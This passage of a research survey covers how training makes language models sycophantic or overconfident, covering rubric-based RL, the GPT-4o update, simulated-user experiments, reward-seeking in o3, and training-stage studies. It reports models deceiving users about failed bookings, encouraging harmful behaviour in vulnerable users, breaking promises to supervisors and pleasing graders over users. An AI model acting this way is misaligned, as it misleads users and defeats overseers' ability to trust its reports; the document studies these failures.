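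The Meta team chose 20 values that sound desirable, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they used one rubric that stressed it and another that favoured its opposite. They asked Claude Opus for criteria to assess each value without mentioning sycophancy, but many of the resulting rubrics defined the value partly as agreement. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

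The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, on each rubric. The copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their group of eight. GRPO divides each answer's distance from that average by the spread of scores in the group, so a small scoring advantage for agreement can affect training as much as a large one. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the team did not use the human preference labels, so any difference between the copies came from the rubrics.

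After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to stress a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, 2.95 percentage points more than the 36.93% for those trained to suppress it. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points, followed by narrative integrity (accepting the user's account of events) at 4.66 and social harmony at 3.97. A copy trained with a neutral rubric did so on 37.89% of prompts, so about two-thirds of the average gap came from stressing a value, which raised inappropriate agreement, and the rest came from suppressing it, which lowered inappropriate agreement.

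The gap grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500. This is the experiment's best evidence for amplification, because the rubrics stayed the same and only the amount of optimisation changed. The final gap is still small, equivalent to multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.13, compared with 2.72 in the worked example at β = 1. Some of the rubrics were blunt. The one for user compliance penalised any answer that corrected the user's claims, yet its gap was only 3.73 points. The average gap nearly doubled over the last 500 steps, so longer training might have widened it further.

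Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected the values to show the effect. They started with 3,602 values and value categories observed in real conversations with AI systems, had Claude rate them on whether they would lead a judge to reward sycophancy, and tested the top 200 on 20 scenarios before choosing the final set. The result shows that an innocent-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often rubrics in commercial use do so. The effect might also be weaker in larger models or with other training algorithms.

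The team repeated the experiment with 20 random values. Stressing some of them, such as self-expression or awareness of context, raised inappropriate agreement. Stressing others, such as clinical precision or realistic expectations, lowered it.

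## Training on the approval of users and graders

Companies that run chatbots can collect judgements more cheaply from their users than from paid raters. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and the company can turn those clicks into a reward. The person who clicks usually wrote the prompt, sees only one answer, and may be unable to tell whether it is right. The best-known failure of this kind of training was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

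### The GPT-4o update

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reinforcement learning stage combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it, and that the weight on each signal helped determine how the model behaved. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

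None of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. Results from offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some disliked the change in tone and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

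Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in a trial. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are honest.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday night OpenAI was trying to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

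OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval. The change might penalise flattery that people later regret, but participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to reuse a chatbot that flattered them. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, giving its expert testers more say, and blocking launches over problems such as deception even when user trials looked good.

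The episode cannot show that thumbs-up data makes models sycophantic, although it is often cited as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. It also reversed all the changes together, so the recovery does not identify the cause either. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that each change may have contributed.

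Changes that look harmless individually could have this effect when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scored corrections 0.25 points higher than agreeing answers, and that each of three changes reduced this lead by 0.1. Any one change would leave corrections 0.15 points ahead, but all three together would put agreeing answers 0.05 points ahead. Testing each change separately, as OpenAI did before combining them, would miss the reversal.

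### An experiment with simulated users

About half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training on user approval under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round. The training algorithm, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each reply, the kind of data that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce.

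In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This is clearer evidence of dishonesty than a rise in agreement, because the model had received the error message and could not just have been mistaken.

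The other settings covered therapy-like conversations, advice about risky choices, and politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds and began to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated harmful replies poorly, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest. The result also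 held when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

The odds formula for optimisation helps explain why the sensible majority of users did not protect the minority. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals what kind of user is writing, the reward for that kind of user determines the answer. Sensible ratings from the other 98% would help only if the model could not tell the groups apart or if training on one group also changed its answers to the other.

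This targeted behaviour is hard to detect with general tests. The team ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their trained models, and the scores often did not change even when every user in training was gameable. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. OpenAI's plan to add sycophancy tests is sensible, but a test with standard prompts could miss a model that flatters only certain people.

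Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, which improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch than a false confirmation.

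The study is better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o episode because the experimenters changed little besides the reward. But they picked settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real users would reward such behaviour. The results may also overstate the danger of training on paid raters, since a model usually has no information about its rater and cannot tailor its answer to them.

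### Learning what the grader wants

Instead of the fairly specific habit of flattering users, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The grader could be a reward model, a set of unit tests, or a system that monitors the model after release. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

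The team, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, separated the two by varying what models were taught about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The team trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy wrote code in the style that the grader rewarded in its training documents, the model was following the grader.

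The grader's preferences had to conflict with the user's, because a model taught only that the grader likes list comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to help users. The researchers taught the preferences through training documents rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

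They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The conflicts were between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

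In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
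|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Which of the two versions was more dishonest therefore depended on the belief they held. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a test that put pressure on the model to falsify regulatory reports. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late version planned to break its promise before making it.

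To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please a known party. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the three other tests, however, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that version was weakly trained, but the result is a reason to trust the measured change between o3 versions more than the exact level of reward-seeking measured in any one of them.

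The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions to the public. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after the stage with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model noticeably reward-seeking. Olmo may have had too little of it, or the method may work less well on that model.

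### Why varied training might matter

Such conflicting results could be partly explained by how varied the training tasks were. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues set out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

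Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful answers. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind of task could have produced all of them. If they come in equal numbers from 100 kinds of task, each such trick is reinforced at most ten times, but working out what the grader wants could still have produced all 1,000 answers.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even when it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough. Neither result establishes that variety caused the trend in o3. Testing that would require training copies of the same model on narrower and broader sets of tasks, with the same amount of computing.

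### Pleasing the grader and agreeing with the user

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, suggests "grader-sycophancy" as another name for reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on both Apollo studies, uses the term for a model that tries to please whatever form of oversight it imagines. Such a model may flatter users if it expects them to grade it on how pleasant its answers are, but correct them if it expects a fact-checker.

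Pleasing the grader can also mean disregarding the user. In an example from the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The model ignored a simple request to score well, but a test for sycophancy towards users would not count this as a failure.

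A model can also flatter users without any notion of a grader. The models that Williams and colleagues studied need not have reasoned about rewards. A habit of agreeing with users should show up whenever a user is wrong, whoever is grading. Reward-seeking is harder to test for, because the model may be honest whenever it expects honesty to be graded. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which would have looked reassuring without the 87% figure for comparison.

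## The training stage at which sycophancy appears

The experiments with simulated users showed that rewarding a model for approval can make it sycophantic. But ordinary chat models may have already agreed with users before anyone rewarded them for it. Researchers can find out by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

The earliest tests gave conflicting results. Perez and colleagues (2022) described a user's background and opinions to a model, then asked which side of an argument the model took. Large base models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's larger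 PaLM models agreed with users more often, and that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased agreement further. Flan-PaLM 8B, a tuned version, repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

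These models came from different companies, and outsiders could not inspect their training data. Several developers have since published their data and checkpoints, which allows a closer comparison.

### Before and after preference training

Yang and colleagues tested three open models at every main training stage: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B (an Allen Institute model built on Meta's Llama 3.1) and SmolLM3 3B (from the company Hugging Face). They used three benchmarks. In the first, a user disputes the model's answer to a mathematical or medical question, and the score is the share of challenges that make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. The second is the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, where a score of 50% is neutral. The third is ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, with the score averaged over four measures, including validating the user and avoiding clear guidance.

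| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
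| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. SFT had much larger effects, raising the opinion and social scores by 8 to 35 points and making all three models less likely than their base versions to give up a correct answer.

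The 92% figure somewhat understates how much the later stages add on the opinion test, because a model with no tendency to side with users would still score 50%. Counting only points above 50%, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its preference-trained score after SFT, and Olmo 3 had 68% of its final score.

Some changes also cancel out in the averages. In Olmo 3, preference training raised the share of correct answers that the model gave up from 46.9% to 53.5% in mathematics, but lowered it from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine. ELEPHANT includes posts by forum users whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training made the model gentler in tone and more willing to question the writer's account. The share of replies that validated the writer rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, while the share that accepted the writer's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%.

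Olmo 3's largest late increase came after preference training, during the RLVR stage, when its opinion score rose by 11.7 points, compared with 1.5 for Tülu 3. Biases in the language model that graded responses to the stage's general chat prompts could explain the increase. Testing this would require rerunning the stage without those prompts, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

Researchers searched the training data for sycophancy by finding a direction in each model's internal activations that separated sycophantic answers from others, then measuring how far along it the training examples lay. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and preference data had similar average scores, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. The SFT data also included 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data.

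This part of the study is less convincing. Olmo 3's top-scoring dataset consists of mathematical word problems about invented people, so the direction may partly track names and cheerful wording. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because DPO learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. Preferred answers did score higher than rejected ones in all three families.

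### Following a claim and giving up an answer

Some of the disagreement about base models arises because a model's answer can change for two reasons. The user's claim may carry a lot of weight, or the model may have only barely favoured its own answer. Yao and colleagues separated the two by reading the probabilities that models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B":

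firmness = log(P(model's own answer) / P(suggested answer)), without the claim

push = firmness − the same quantity with the claim added

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. In an invented example, a base model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 20%. Its firmness is log 3, or about 1.1, so a claim with a push of 1.5 puts Sydney ahead. A post-trained model that gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 1% has a firmness of about 4.6, and the same push leaves Canberra about 21 times as likely as Sydney. The second model appears to resist the user better, although the claim moved both models equally.

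Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's own answer 2 to 20 times as large. This larger lead, rather than a weaker effect of the claim, is why released models changed their answers less often than base models when the prompt contained a claim.

Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's claim generally influenced the model more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons between each base model and its released descendants on four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

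Much of this apparent deference may be a response to seeing an option repeated. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which answer is correct, but it had between half and all the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion had only about one log-odds unit more effect than this sentence did. In the released versions of Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the difference was two to four units. Base models thus have a weak tendency to defer, and post-training often strengthens it.

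The pattern was different when a user challenged a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three of the four base models gave usable replies, and these three mostly kept their answers, almost always keeping the ones they held firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did when the answers were held equally firmly. Most released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers, and they abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

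Preference training did not consistently increase models' tendency to give up their answers either. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and preference training reduced it. In Olmo 2, it grew through SFT, preference training and the final stage.

The effect was stronger when the user named an alternative. The sentence "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply. Olmo 2's post-trained checkpoints accepted the user's wrong answer on all the questions they had answered most firmly. Giving up a firm answer is closer to dishonesty than agreeing with the user on a question the model found difficult, although a bare contradiction might also shift the model's estimate. The study measured only the letter that a model would give as its answer, so the results might differ for longer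 replies with reasoning.

The distinction helps reconcile the studies that found sycophancy in base models with those that attributed it to post-training, since they often measured different behaviours. It cannot explain why nostalgebraist disagreed with Perez and colleagues, because both used opinions stated in the prompt. Yao and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from Genadi and colleagues (2026), whose small base models abandoned about half their answers when challenged without being given a reason.

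In a much larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) also found models yielding in conversation before post-training. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one model's path from pretraining to release. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves so that it was the same for every checkpoint. In one item, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts, and the assistant's scripted answer calls this either wrong or acceptable. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

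The main score is how much more often a model changes the first verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. The neutral remark is an important control because Olmo 3, at the end of its first pretraining phase, changed the verdict 46% of the time without any pressure.

Models began yielding at different stages of training. In Olmo 3, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the training text began to include instructions and answers. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its earliest available pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the score typically changed by 0.11, up or down, between the base and released models.

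Huang and Cai's results differ from those of Yao and colleagues partly because Huang and Cai planted the verdicts, and a model may easily abandon a verdict it would not have chosen. Yao and colleagues counted only answers that the model itself had got right. Huang and Cai also planted both verdicts on every item, so some of the changes they counted were corrections.

Their most useful test measured how well the questions each checkpoint yielded on predicted those the released model yielded on, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the checkpoint's pattern of yielding adds nothing. Base models had a median score of 0.03. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after preference training.

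These patterns can differ greatly between two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base. On the peanut story, with the same planted verdict, the user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model. Preference training can therefore have an effect even when the average is unchanged, since it may have changed which mistakes the model accepts.

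### How neutral data can pass on sycophancy

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints as Yang and colleagues but found that preference training had a large effect. The share of correct answers that the model gave up rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed at about 32% through RLVR. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%.

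The tests differ in how the user objects. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that named a wrong answer, some backed by an invented journal article, and the SFT model already gave in to most of them. Blank and colleagues used 11 challenges that mostly gave neither a reason nor an alternative answer, such as "That's wrong! Try again." They tested these on 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. When they added challenges that named a wrong answer, all the models gave in more often.

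They traced most of the rise to the pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The large model is more capable, but it also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. The way DPO infers a reward explains why this matters. Suppose that model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers, A and B, one from each model, the probability that C wrote A is

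p_C(A) · p_R(B) / (p_C(A) · p_R(B) + p_C(B) · p_R(A)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward for answering like C and unlike R. Anything C does more often than R gets a positive reward, whether or not the developers wanted it. By this reasoning, the reward for giving in to a challenge would be roughly log 22.5, or 3.1.

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. Training on the original labels produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% for the swapped labels. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

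The preference pairs did not appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. None of those 11 showed the model giving in to a false correction. Preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9% of the time, compared with 6.4% for rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

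This mechanism differs from the one Shapira and colleagues describe, in which comparisons that favour agreement create a reward for agreement. Here the comparisons favoured correction, and the model still became more sycophantic. The formula does not explain the experimental finding that training on ordinary prompts changes how a model handles a challenge it has hardly ever seen.

The finding also means the problem is hard to fix by cleaning the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked most suspicious did not reduce sycophancy, and about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to reproduce the full effect.

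Results from Tülu 3 suggest that the choice of teachers matters more than preference training itself. Training on its original pairs, which came from a wide mix of models, slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models and repeated the training, sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training did not raise SmolLM3's scores, even though one of its two preference datasets, judging by its name, used the same two Qwen models. However, that dataset trains the model's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off for their tests, so SmolLM3 is not a clear counterexample.

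SFT can also pass on sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to imitate the preferred answers without showing it the rejected ones, sycophancy rose, but by less than half as much as under DPO.

A change of tone can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and factual content, then used SFT to train five models on the results. Across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so roughly 4 of those points reflect greater sycophancy and the rest a general loss of accuracy. When the user also expressed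 an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the errors. The researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on those. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. SFT can also reduce sycophancy when it is designed to do so. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on examples in which the truth of a statement was unrelated to the user's opinion, and the model then repeated users' opinions up to 10.0% less often.

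The warmth experiment involved no preference comparisons, but the five models had already been through post-training. They might have learned to link warmth with inaccuracy then, if raters rewarded warmth over accuracy, or they might have learned it from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. Ibrahim and colleagues raise both possibilities without choosing between them. They also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed some loss of accuracy in the training text.

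### Who wrote the training data

People supplied few of the preferences in the recipes that Yang and colleagues studied in "Don't Blame The Preferences". The two Qwen models supplied about half of Olmo 3's pairs, and GPT-4.1 picked nearly all the rest from the answers of 23 open models. A GPT model also judged the answers in Tülu 3's pairs. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data, so the three families are not three independent tests.

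We can therefore conclude little from these results about RLHF on human votes. Preference data from Chatbot Arena, or the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added before the GPT-4o episode, could have a larger effect than the pairs used here. Yang and colleagues made one small check with about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies. The reply that users preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52–53% of pairs. That is barely above chance, but people wrote these replies for a forum, and a chatbot's replies may differ.

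A second problem is that a model can pick up habits from the preference-trained models that wrote its SFT data, as Olmo 3 could have from GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the SFT answers in these recipes, and the names of several SmolLM3 datasets list Qwen3-32B as a source. The imitation experiment by Blank and colleagues shows that a model can pick up sycophancy this way, but nobody has measured how much the models trained with these recipes did.

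Even Olmo 3's base model was trained on answers from earlier chat models, because its midtraining text includes a version of Tülu 3's SFT dataset. The jump in sycophancy that Huang and Cai found in midtraining could therefore also come from those models.

Older models are more informative here because Google trained them before ChatGPT's release, when the web contained little chatbot text. PaLM's larger base models already agreed with users' opinions. Flan-PaLM, which Google tuned on existing academic datasets with no preference stage, agreed more. Perez and colleagues found that RLHF did not increase the agreement already present in large base models. Pretraining and SFT can evidently make a model repeat a user's opinions without preference training, either of that model or of another model whose text it learned from.

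The origin of the other habit, dropping a correct answer when challenged, is less clear. Yao and colleagues found it mainly after post-training. Tülu 3 was the only open recipe in which they could examine SFT separately from the base model, and other chat models had written some of its SFT answers. To find out where the habit starts, researchers could take a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT and fine-tune it on answers written by people. They could then train one copy on human votes and another on a model's votes over the same pairs, and challenge both copies' correct answers after each stage.

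## What post-training does to calibration

A model can mislead people by giving wrong answers with too much confidence, even if it agrees with none of their mistakes. By 2022 researchers had noticed that chat models tended to be overconfident where their base models were not, and many blamed preference training. In later experiments, researchers also found overconfidence after training that used no preferences.

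### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Real answers come with many different levels of confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the same model answers another 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap in that bin is zero and the ECE is 10 points.

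A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The ECE of an overconfident model also falls whenever its accuracy rises, even if its confidence in its wrong answers stays the same.

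Researchers also have to choose which confidence to measure. They can use the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, or the confidence it states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the words, and that either measure can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. The model learns to write a stated percentage as it learns to write other text, so training can change the percentage without changing the underlying probabilities, or the reverse.

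### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration clearly worse. In what the researchers called a quick experiment, versions trained with RLHF appeared very badly calibrated.

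A simple correction called temperature scaling largely repaired calibration on three separate tests. It divides the log-odds between any two answers by a number T, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. All three tests used T = 2.5, which, with two options, turns a probability of 90% into 71% and one of 99% into 86%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature scaling could not undo.

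The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The plots cover all of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Few companies have published anything similar since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

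The confidence a chat model states can be better calibrated than the probabilities it actually gives its answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for answers together with the probability that each was right. They compared these with the models' actual probabilities, which they estimated by asking each question ten times. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 7.8 points using the estimated probabilities and 2.4 using the stated ones. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the errors were 44.5 and 35.0. The error for stated probabilities on TruthfulQA fell to 19.8 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

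The advantage did not always hold. On science questions, Claude 1's error rose from 21.6 to 26.5 points when it stated a confidence for a single guess. Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence only in models already trained with RLHF, so their results do not show that RLHF improved its calibration. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF also makes stated confidence too high.

### Why probabilities become too extreme

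Pretraining favours good calibration as a side effect. Suppose a model picks the right one of two cities 60% of the time on questions like the one about Australia's capital. Pretraining penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the city it picks a probability of 60%.

Training on a reward instead favours always giving the answer with the highest average reward. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model's favoured city is right 60% of the time. If the model names that city 60% of the time and the other city 40% of the time, its average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always names its favoured city, its average score is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the favoured answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60%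 of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that training for average reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

Training on human preferences concentrates probability in the same way. Even if only 73 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, a model that was equally likely to write either one before training will write A more than 99% of the time afterward at β = 5. Xiao, Hou and colleagues call this "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Raters also reward tone and agreement, so an answer's probability comes to reflect both how highly raters would score it and how likely it is to be true.

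The larger leads that Yao and colleagues measured after post-training fit this account, but a larger lead indicates overconfidence only if accuracy has not risen to match.

### When rescaling can undo the damage

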